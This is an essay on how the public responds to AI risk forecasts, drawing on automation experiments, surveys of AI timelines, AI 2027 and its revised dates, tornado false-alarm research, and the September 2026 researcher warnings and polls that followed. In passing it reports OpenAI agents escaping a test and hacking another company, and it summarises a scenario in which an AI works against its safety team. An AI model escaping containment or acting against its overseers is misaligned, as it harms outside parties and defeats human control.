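Zhang had already found that warnings about automation did little to change people's politics. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three experiments in which Zhang told Americans about the jobs that automation could eliminate, to see whether they would then worry less about immigration and trade, which economists consider smaller threats to employment. In all three, people kept their views on both. They also didn't become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for automation, as Zhang explained in the Berkman Klein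 Center's *no rage against machines* (2019).

Zhang's participants had taken in at least some of the information. According to Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, they corrected their views of how much automation threatened American jobs. But they did not draw the political conclusion Zhang was looking for.

Ladreit, an economist, ran another experiment to find out why. In August and September 2022, 2,977 Americans read a news-style article about a food manufacturer that was laying off a fifth of its workers. Two groups read that machines would replace the workers, and a control group was given no reason for the lay-offs. Because everyone read about lay-offs, any difference between the groups came from the mention of machines. By the calculation above, three groups of about 990 could reliably detect an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, which matches Ladreit's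 figure.

Learning that automation was responsible did not increase support for government intervention. Readers became more anxious about American jobs in general, but not about their own occupations. They were also more likely to think companies were justified in automating. People who think machines will take other people's jobs, and that employers are entitled to install them, have little reason to demand a new policy.

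Support for some policies also had little room to rise. Close to 75 percent of participants favoured retraining and financial help for displaced workers after reading about lay-offs with no stated cause.

Unlike some other experiments, Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* did find a change in policy preferences. American workers who were given information about the probability of job loss in their own occupations changed how much taxation and how many government handouts they preferred. A warning about one's own occupation may change preferences more than a story about the economy. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Ladreit describes Zhang's experiments as also telling people their own chances of losing their jobs.

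The pessimistic statement that Battiston and colleagues tested also increased demand for government action, but it contained both a prediction of job losses and a promise to protect workers, and either may explain the increase.

Zhang had varied the time frame more simply in a 2018 survey of Americans, conducted with Allan Dafoe for GovAI, a research centre on the governance of AI. According to GovAI's *Trend across time*, they asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, either in the next ten, twenty or fifty years or with no period given. More people disagreed than agreed, about a quarter did not know, and the period made no significant difference to the answers.

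Zhang and Dafoe found this puzzling, because one would expect machines to take over more work as time passes. They suggested that people might expect ten years of disruption, then a recovery as institutions adapted. If so, 2060 could sound less threatening than 2030 even if psychological distance had no effect. However, the 2018 question did not include a date for the arrival of advanced AI, so people could combine the stated period with whatever forecast they already believed.

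### When the public expects advanced AI

Knowing what people believed before reading the forecasts makes Menon and Zhang's results easier to interpret. Surveys of these beliefs disagree, largely because they asked about different things in different ways.

GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports the 2018 survey's forecasts. Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 people how likely it was that machines would be better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks within ten, twenty and fifty years. The median answer was a 54 percent chance by 2028. Americans gave similar answers in a pilot survey the year before, which asked about computers with the intelligence of an average person.

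Another American survey, AIMS, asked about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences. In 2023 the median forecast was that it would arrive in five years (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2024). *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports on a Swedish survey about several possible developments, including mass unemployment and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

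| Survey | What people forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2017 pilot | Computers as intelligent as an average person | Median likelihood of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067 |
| United States, 2018 | Machines better than the median human at almost all economic tasks | Median likelihood of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068 |
| United States, 2023 | Sentient AI | Median forecast of five years |
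| Sweden, published 2025 | AGI | 28.4% expected it, with a typical date more than 20 years away |
| Sweden, published 2025 | Mass unemployment due to AI | 40.9% expected it |

Americans in 2018 seem to have been far more confident about advanced AI than Swedes were several years later, after ChatGPT. National differences could explain some of the gap, but differences between the questions probably explain more. The American survey asked everyone for three probabilities, so even people who had never thought about the subject had to choose numbers. People often answer about 50 percent when they have no idea. The Swedish survey counted the people who expected each development to happen at all, so someone who thought AGI had a 40 percent chance of arriving would probably not be among the 28.4 percent.

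The date also depends on how researchers summarize the answers, and a journalist could honestly report either 2028 or 2026 from the 2018 survey. The median person thought advanced AI had a 54 percent chance of arriving by 2028. Zhang and Dafoe also fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which put the 50 percent point at 2026.

Definitions matter too, because people can believe that a chatbot will soon have feelings without expecting it to replace a nurse. GovAI's overview of the field, *What does the public think about AI*, describes AI as "a varied and shifting concept" for opinion research. Experts face the same difficulty but are more likely to know which definition a survey uses.

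People with more technical knowledge have tended to give later dates. In 2018, Americans with degrees in computer science or engineering put the chance of advanced AI by 2028 at 48 percent on average, compared with 55 percent among other Americans. In Sweden, people who rated their knowledge of AI more highly gave slightly later dates for an uncontrollable superintelligence. Only a quarter of those invited to take the Swedish survey did so, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

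AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had put the 50 percent point at 2061, although for a stricter standard in which machines beat all humans at every task. Experts have since moved their dates much closer, so the public's early guesses now look less naive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected in April and May 2026 from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. Their answers don't show what the public thinks. The institute asked them about a described scenario of "rapid AI progress", and surveys of the public would be easier to compare if they did the same.

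### Why a closer date made so little difference

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worried people more because it was more credible. A claim that AI would be able to do most jobs within two years may have sounded like hype in March 2024. Doubts about it had some justification, since 2026 is almost over and AI has not replaced most workers. This explanation fits the odd result for 2060 better than the others, but the experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

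If participants did not believe the dates they read, the experiment is weaker evidence about what would happen if they did. Suppose that expecting AI ten years sooner raises support for a basic income by 5 percentage points. A short text that moves people's expectations by only one year would then raise support by about half a point, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect. Something similar may have happened here, because participants barely changed their estimates of when automation would take jobs. Menon and Zhang showed that reading a closer date has little effect, but not that people would be calm if they were convinced AI would take their jobs within two years.

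People may also have already expected advanced AI soon, so a forecast of 2026 or 2030 told them nothing new. The 2018 survey offers some support for this. However, someone who expected AI by 2028 should have found a forecast of 2060 reassuring, yet only the 2060 group worried significantly more. The Swedish results also suggest that many people do not expect AI to cause mass unemployment at any date.

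Expecting AI soon does not seem to be enough to make people oppose it. In the 2018 survey, only 27 percent of Americans opposed developing machines that could outperform people at most work, while 31 percent were in favour. Support depended heavily on whether people thought the results would be good or bad for humanity (a correlation of 0.69), and a message that changes only the date does not address that judgement.

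People may also have thought that nothing useful could be done in the time available. Retraining a legal clerk as an electrician takes years, whereas a government could in principle start paying a basic income quickly. If lack of time were the main obstacle, an early date might have made basic income more popular and retraining less popular. Menon and Zhang found that shorter timelines generally did not raise support for either.

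Ladreit's experiment also counts against the idea that people reject government help because they think governments are ineffective. Before reading about the lay-offs, one group learned that the World Bank had ranked the US government among the most effective in the world. After the automation story, favourable views of government effectiveness were associated with less support for intervention. Still, people can think a government is competent without thinking that a particular policy would protect their own jobs.

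The most likely explanations seem to be that people don't believe the earlier date and that they feel automation happens to other people. A campaigner who accepted these explanations would spend less effort announcing an earlier date and more giving people reasons to believe it, or showing how automation would affect their own work.

### From jobs to lives

Losing a job is frightening, but it is familiar and people usually recover from it. Most people know someone who has been made redundant, and countries already have unemployment benefits and training schemes. A forecast that AI could kill everyone by 2030 describes a much worse and unprecedented harm. A closer date might increase fear more in that case, or make an already strange claim harder to believe. Neither Menon and Zhang's experiment nor Zhang's earlier ones can show which.

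Participants also read one short text and answered immediately. People may take a date more seriously after hearing it for months from newspapers, employers and politicians, but the survey did not follow anyone long enough to find out. It also took place before the events of 2026, including the Hugging Face incident that made warnings more believable in the dial tests. The date may have more effect on people who already find the harm believable.

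Researchers could test this with an experiment that randomly varies the date, the harm and the evidence for it. They would need to ask participants how credible they found the forecast and when they themselves expected the harm, then question them again some weeks later. Each group in a comparison would need about 6,300 people, ten times as many as Menon and Zhang had, to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, which is about 2.5 percentage points on an evenly divided question.

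## AI 2027 and the cost of a forecast that misses its date

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). The forecast tells a story in which AI overtakes people at every task during 2027 and, in one of two endings, later kills everyone. *AI 2027* is long and has charts, footnotes and a plot, whereas Menon and Zhang's survey participants had read only a short text about a date. It also reached people in power. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The authors have since publicly revised their forecasts, first to later dates and then to much earlier ones.

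### A scenario with a year in its title

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group, left OpenAI in 2024. In 2021 he had written a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander, his co-author on AI 2027, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the 2021 scenario could almost pass for a slightly garbled history of the four years that followed. For the new scenario, the authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people.

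In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research. By the autumn of 2027, its safety researchers suspect that the latest agent, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. A committee of officials and executives must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

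The story splits at that point. In the "race" ending the company carries on, and some years later AI kills everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the "slowdown" ending people remain in control. AI 2027 presents slowing down as the better choice, but it does not offer either ending as a plan. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy.

Eli Lifland and his co-authors were less certain than the precise story in *AI 2027* suggests. They thought the final climb, from AI that could do most of a research engineer's job to AI better than all humans at everything, might be up to five times slower or faster than they had described. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they had chosen the most likely answer to each large question and then forced themselves to fill in details that were individually unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10 or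 20 percent chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story. A scenario built this way is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, even if no other single story is more likely.

The year was a best guess of the same kind. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at 50 percent, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48 percent over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year is only 25 percent, and the median falls in 2029. This forecaster could honestly put 2027 in a title while seeing a 75 percent chance that the year would end without AGI.

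Few people who see a title will make that calculation. In November 2025, seven months after the scenario was published, the authors added a note at the top explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been only the most likely year.

### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI have changed over time. The older dates are partly reconstructed from public remarks.

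| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Over the four years before publication, Lifland's had moved nearly thirty years in the opposite direction. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI progress, where they could measure it, was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and raised the estimate to about 75 percent when more data came in.

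News outlets reported the revisions in January 2026 as a retreat from a predicted date for the end of the world. The Guardian opened its story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a leading "doomsayer" having second thoughts. The business magazine *Inc* claimed in a headline that he had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027, although humanity survives that year in both of the scenario's endings.

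The AI Futures Project complained that several of these articles had compared the old modal year with a new median or with the output of a new computer model, which made the change look larger than it was. Some had also attributed to Kokotajlo a model result that used Lifland's assumptions. The criticism is fair, but the group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. The Guardian's article also seems to have been more careful than its headline. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of the article, it described 2027 as a "most likely" estimate and said that some of the team had expected later dates.

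The forecasts then began to move back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight further change.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecast on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Five days earlier METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The update calculated that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. The forecasters' model had given less than a 4 percent chance of this happening so soon.

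Before the METR report, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, and he gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of them thought it likely to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their simpler methods gave dates for the AI researcher from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods drew on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

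They also called for an immediate pause or a substantial slowdown. But the update's title continued "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which encourages the same misreading they had spent January correcting.

The press was more careful this time. Croxton's Defense One report, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), kept "may" in a headline about superintelligence arriving as soon as the following year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry", but also explained that the people who worry about extreme risks from AI are a small circle and that many of their premises are disputed. It noted that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, and that research OpenAI published the same month had found only a small increase in its own models' rate of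 progress on a similar measure.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worried that some people were starting to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

### Do named dates waste credibility?

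Two early critics of *AI 2027* questioned whether its scenario was right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction, Antena 3 reported. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote an international report on AI safety, thought that many forecasters had overestimated how quickly the real world changes.

Some people who share the authors' fears have a different complaint, that the date does harm even if the authors sincerely believe it. They expect the public to remember a confident prediction of 2027, whatever caveats the footnotes contained. If life continues as normal in 2028, people who gave later dates will lose credibility as well. Supporters may also burn out. Someone who works as though the world has two years left may have no energy by 2033, when it might be needed more. Research that takes fifteen years may go unfunded if funders all favour projects that would help within a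 few years.

These critics also point out that early dates spread more easily than late ones. A forecast for a later date, such as 2035, rarely gets a website with animated charts and a professional writer to make the story exciting. Even if every forecaster is honest, the public therefore hears from the most alarmed ones first and may mistake their dates for the consensus.

The simplest defence is that the authors reported what they believed. Kokotajlo's record suggests that he did, since his median was 2027 when the group began drafting and 2028 when it published, and he announced the changes that made him look wrong. This defence is weaker for the title, because Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues also argued that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. People can't check the Doomsday Clock this way because it gives no date.

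Defenders add that the near-term possibilities deserve attention first. If AI becomes dangerous in 2035, governments will have time to respond after 2030, but if it becomes dangerous in 2027, they have to start at once. This is a good reason to prepare for an early date, even an unlikely one, but it does not justify calling that date the expected one. Preparing for a date is easily confused with expecting it. Mowshowitz avoided this confusion when he wrote that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it would fail if nothing happened in 2027.

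Nobody has measured whether *AI 2027* damaged its authors' credibility or exhausted their supporters. As with the twelve-year climate deadline, both sides are guessing about psychology. The authors could easily have avoided part of the dispute by giving their median estimates and the chance of a later date next to the title.

### Why most justified warnings are followed by nothing

Economists and weather forecasters use a rule to decide when a precaution is worth taking. Suppose a harm has probability p and would cause a loss of L, and a precaution that costs C would prevent it. Without the precaution, the average loss is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L.

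If C is 2 and L is 100, the threshold is 2 percent. A warning of a 10 percent chance of harm is well above that. Ignoring it would mean an average loss of 10, compared with 2 for acting. But nine times in ten there would be no harm even if nobody acted. The chance that three independent warnings like this all pass without harm is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent. For ten warnings it is 35 percent.

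Years without harm should lower a listener's trust in a warner, but by less than people tend to assume. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the warner's figure of 10 percent is right and that the true figure is 1 percent. After three such warnings pass without harm, the listener should lower the chance that the warner is right from 50 to about 43 percent. If the warner had said 90 percent each time, that chance would fall to about one in a thousand. A warner who says "10 percent by 2027" will therefore lose far more trust than they deserve to if the public hears only "2027".

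The same calculation can include the critics' argument about credibility. Suppose each false alarm does damage worth 5 by making people less responsive in future. The expected cost of a warning is then 2, plus 5 times the chance that nothing happens. Acting is now worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above about 6.7 percent, instead of 2 percent. On these figures a warning at 10 percent is still justified, but one at 5 percent is not, so someone who warns often about small risks could do more harm than good.

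These numbers are illustrations, and real disputes about AI are partly about what the numbers should be. If the precaution works only half the time, the basic threshold doubles to 4 percent. A long worldwide halt to AI development could do harm equal to much more than 2 percent of what it protects, for example by delaying medicines, and some people who expect great benefits from AI think it would. Warnings about AI are also seldom independent. If three forecasts depend on the same assumption and it is mistaken, all three will fail, so a listener should count them as little more than one.

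### Is this another technology panic?

Past panics about novels, comic books and video games tell us little about AI warnings, though people who doubt these warnings often say they have heard it all before. Critics feared that each would ruin the young, and later generations found these fears silly. But those fears were mostly about morals and behaviour, whereas some of AI's own developers say it could kill people on a huge scale.

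Warnings from scientists and engineers are a better comparison, and their record is mixed. Franck's group predicted the date of the Soviet bomb almost exactly. None of the hazards that biologists discussed at Asilomar had appeared by 1991, and people still disagree about whether the year 2000 problem was a false alarm. Anyone can make a new warning look foolish or certain by citing only the failures or only the successes.

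Sceptics have a stronger argument from the history of AI. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Other researchers made similar promises, and they were badly wrong. Someone who remembers those promises has good reason to discount a date given by an enthusiast.

Recent forecasts have instead mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and people with strong records at predicting world events had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Only the heads of AI companies had generally been too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd had an interest in this result because he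 had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he judged his own forecasts too slow as well.

None of these forecasts was about the harm itself. As with Franck's group, predicting a capability well does not guarantee predicting the harm well. Comparing AI with past panics cannot settle the question of harm, because the comparison doesn't address the evidence that AI systems deceive people or escape control.

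### False alarms about tornadoes and icy roads

The best evidence on how false alarms affect people comes from weather forecasting. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, because forecasters have to decide within minutes and would rather warn too often than miss a tornado.

The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm records. After adjusting for tornado strength and other influences on casualties, they found that places where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher had 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries. However, they could not observe why people died, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways they did not measure.

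Warning less often also has a downside. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that he saw merit in the weather service's decision to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning. But the stricter standard led forecasters to miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. In their 2009 study, Simmons and Sutter had found that fewer false alarms and earlier warnings had about equal benefits, so forecasters could not save lives simply by trading one for the other.

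Survey results are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people were less likely to have taken protective action in response to a tornado warning if their county had a higher rate of false alarms. But respondents disagreed about what counts as a false alarm, and their impressions of how common false alarms were did not match the official figures or predict how they responded to warnings.

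*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys covering 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and finds no such effect. Residents generally thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are. Neither a county's actual share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because those who often take shelter are the ones who notice when no tornado comes.

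The casualty figures deserve more weight than the surveys, which depend on what people say they do. False alarms probably make some people less likely to respond, but they have not made the public ignore tornado warnings altogether, even after years in which most warnings were wrong.

A laboratory experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from that of other differences between counties. The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting used part of their budget, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. Some participants also saw the probability of freezing.

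Making false alarms slightly less common did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of frost improved both. In an earlier version of the task, salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $6,000, so the cost-loss rule recommended salting whenever the chance of frost was above about 17 percent. A mild night makes the advice look wrong to someone who was only told to salt the roads, but not to someone who knew the chance of frost was 20 percent.

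This is the best support for stating probabilities when warning about AI. But the protection depends on the audience seeing the probability, which the participants had on their screens. Someone who learns about *AI 2027* from a headline in the *Daily Mirror* doesn't see it.

### A harm that can happen only once

The people in these studies learned from repetition. A resident of Alabama may hear dozens of tornado warnings in a lifetime, and the few that come true help keep the rest credible. A warning about human extinction can never gain credibility that way, because nobody would be left to learn from a correct one. Anyone alive to judge past extinction warnings will find that humanity survived after each of them, whether the risk was large or negligible.

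A false-alarm effect could be worse for AI than for tornadoes. After one bad storm, a complacent county can start heeding warnings again, though many people may have died. If the public stopped listening to warnings about AI after 2027 and the danger came in 2032, there might not be another chance to respond better.

Other differences make it unclear whether a missed AI forecast would damage trust more or less than a false tornado warning. Taking shelter from a tornado takes a few minutes, while halting AI development could cost companies billions of dollars, so doubts might spread faster. Tornado warnings come from one official service, whereas AI warnings come from many people with different definitions and dates. After one failed forecast, the public might distrust all AI warnings or only stop listening to the person who made it. We can't tell which from the tornado surveys or the road-salting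 experiment.

Forecasters can partly make up for the missing feedback by predicting events that come before the harm. *AI 2027* did this, so its authors could report in February 2026 that progress was behind the scenario and in November that it had moved ahead of it. An audience that follows these predictions can judge the forecasters without waiting for a catastrophe, but it will learn mainly how well they predict what AI can do, and much less about whether AI will kill anyone.

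### A vivid scenario tested on AI experts

One experiment gives some idea of how a near-term scenario affects AI specialists. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Participants rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", then read a randomly chosen text and rated the statements again.

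The first text was an extract from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. Field chose it as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. The second was a sober explanation of the danger by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The third was an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, did not mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison.

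Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant, and the vivid scenario did no better than the *Wired* article. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. Some objected to arguments that extend a trend line into the future. One compared the reasoning to that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and another complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

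The experiment was too small to show that vivid scenarios have no effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. By the calculation used for Menon and Zhang's experiment, comparing the final ratings of two groups that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.84 standard deviations or more, roughly five times the minimum for their experiment. Asking the same people before and after the reading helps detect smaller effects, but probably not ones as modest as is usual in this kind of research. The texts differed in author, argument and style as well as date, and the tenth of those invited who took part may not be typical of the rest.

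Before the reading, 42 percent of participants agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, and academics agreed much more than safety researchers did. Many experts therefore doubted that AGI was near before they saw any scenario. A story set in 2027 assumes that it is near, so they would probably need to see the evidence for the date before the story could persuade them.

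## AI researchers' warnings of September 2026 and the polls that followed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The same day, two senior colleagues who were keeping their jobs publicly agreed with him. By the end of the month, pollsters had run at least six national surveys of Americans' views on AI. Most respondents said they were worried and wanted companies to slow down, but much of that worry predated the warnings.

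### From a staff petition to a resignation

The warnings followed a summer in which AI companies lost control of some of their systems. In July OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter that month asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In late August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and over 100 other companies signed an open letter calling for collective action to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person (TheWrap, 2026).

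OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated what their models had done. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Coxon had spent three years at the two companies on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway". He did not ask the general public to do anything in particular.

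Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but current employees had seldom backed them so openly. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on overseeing models, said he was writing in a personal capacity. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes a warning from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit that week.

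| Who | Harm | Date | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all", as a belief he attributed to the people building it | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | Human extinction or something similarly bad | Possibly in the next few years | None given |
| Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "In the very near term" | "A meaningful risk" |

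Coxon's deadline is around 2030, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, merged the two by opening with the statement that all three Anthropic researchers had warned of destruction "this decade". Hubinger had also written that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising once AI could improve itself. That qualification was easy to leave out when repeating his warning. His probability was retained better than the IPCC's ranges or the medians behind *AI 2027*, perhaps because it was in the sentence that people quoted. Reuters and the British radio station LBC both repeated "more than 10 percent" weeks later.

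The number was not new. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something as severe, and 10 percent when the question specified losing control of advanced AI. The 2026 warnings came from different people and reached a larger audience. By 11 September, X had counted more than 100 million views of Coxon's posts, Ghaffary reported, though one person can account for many views.

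Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing down, arguing that the industry's leaders "owe it to humanity to try". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said it was time to pace development. Altman had argued in 2023 that people in democratic countries were better off cheering OpenAI on. Anthropic did not offer to slow down alone, and a spokesperson told Ghaffary that the company wanted a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases together.

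### Single polls, and what they asked

A poll commissioned by Politico produced the most alarming headline, that 63 percent of Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one. The 17 percent were far more pessimistic than Hubinger. "Moderate" could mean a 2 percent chance to one person and a 30 percent chance to another, so the 63 percent combines very different beliefs.

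The highest figure for concern came from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38 percent of respondents were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own, 52 percent chose humans and 33 percent chose agents. Many of those worried about survival were therefore probably not thinking of the loss of control that Hubinger and Christiano described.

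Other pollsters asked more about what companies and governments should do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, and thought the country needed to compete with China. The Reuters/Ipsos poll asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

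| Poll | Interviews | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity; 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Most wanted to slow development but not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | 73% worried that companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm; 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% bad |
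| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, adults | 64% thought development too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, adults | 73% were concerned about human survival; 86% supported independent safety standards, even if these slowed development |

Support for a halt depended heavily on which answers a poll offered. When Politico's respondents chose between pausing and continuing, 48 percent wanted to pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down. Only the Quinnipiac poll let people say they wanted AI development to slow down but not stop.

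The arguments in a poll question seem to matter less than the answer options. In April 2023 YouGov asked each of 1,000 people one of three randomly assigned questions about a six-month pause. Support was 57 percent when the question gave no arguments, 61 percent when it mentioned the technology leaders' fears, and 60 percent when it also included the critics' reply.

Merely mentioning a danger can raise concern about it. In the same poll, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race, but 66 percent were concerned that nuclear weapons, only one possible cause, would bring it about. AI came fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. When researchers in a later British survey asked people to name the three most likely causes of extinction without giving them a list, only about 9 percent mentioned AI, while 58 percent mentioned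 climate change.

### What repeated questions show

Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), an opinion column, called Politico's result a "sea change in less than a year". It compared that result with a December 2025 poll in which Americans were split over data centres. The two polls asked different questions, so the comparison cannot show that opinion changed.

YouGov has asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The first poll, of 20,810 adults, came just after the letter calling for a pause. Respondents had already answered a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have primed them. YouGov's second poll that April avoided this problem, and 46 percent of respondents were concerned, the same as in the first.

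Later figures come from YouGov (2023, 2025), MarketingProfs (for the 2024 result) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026).

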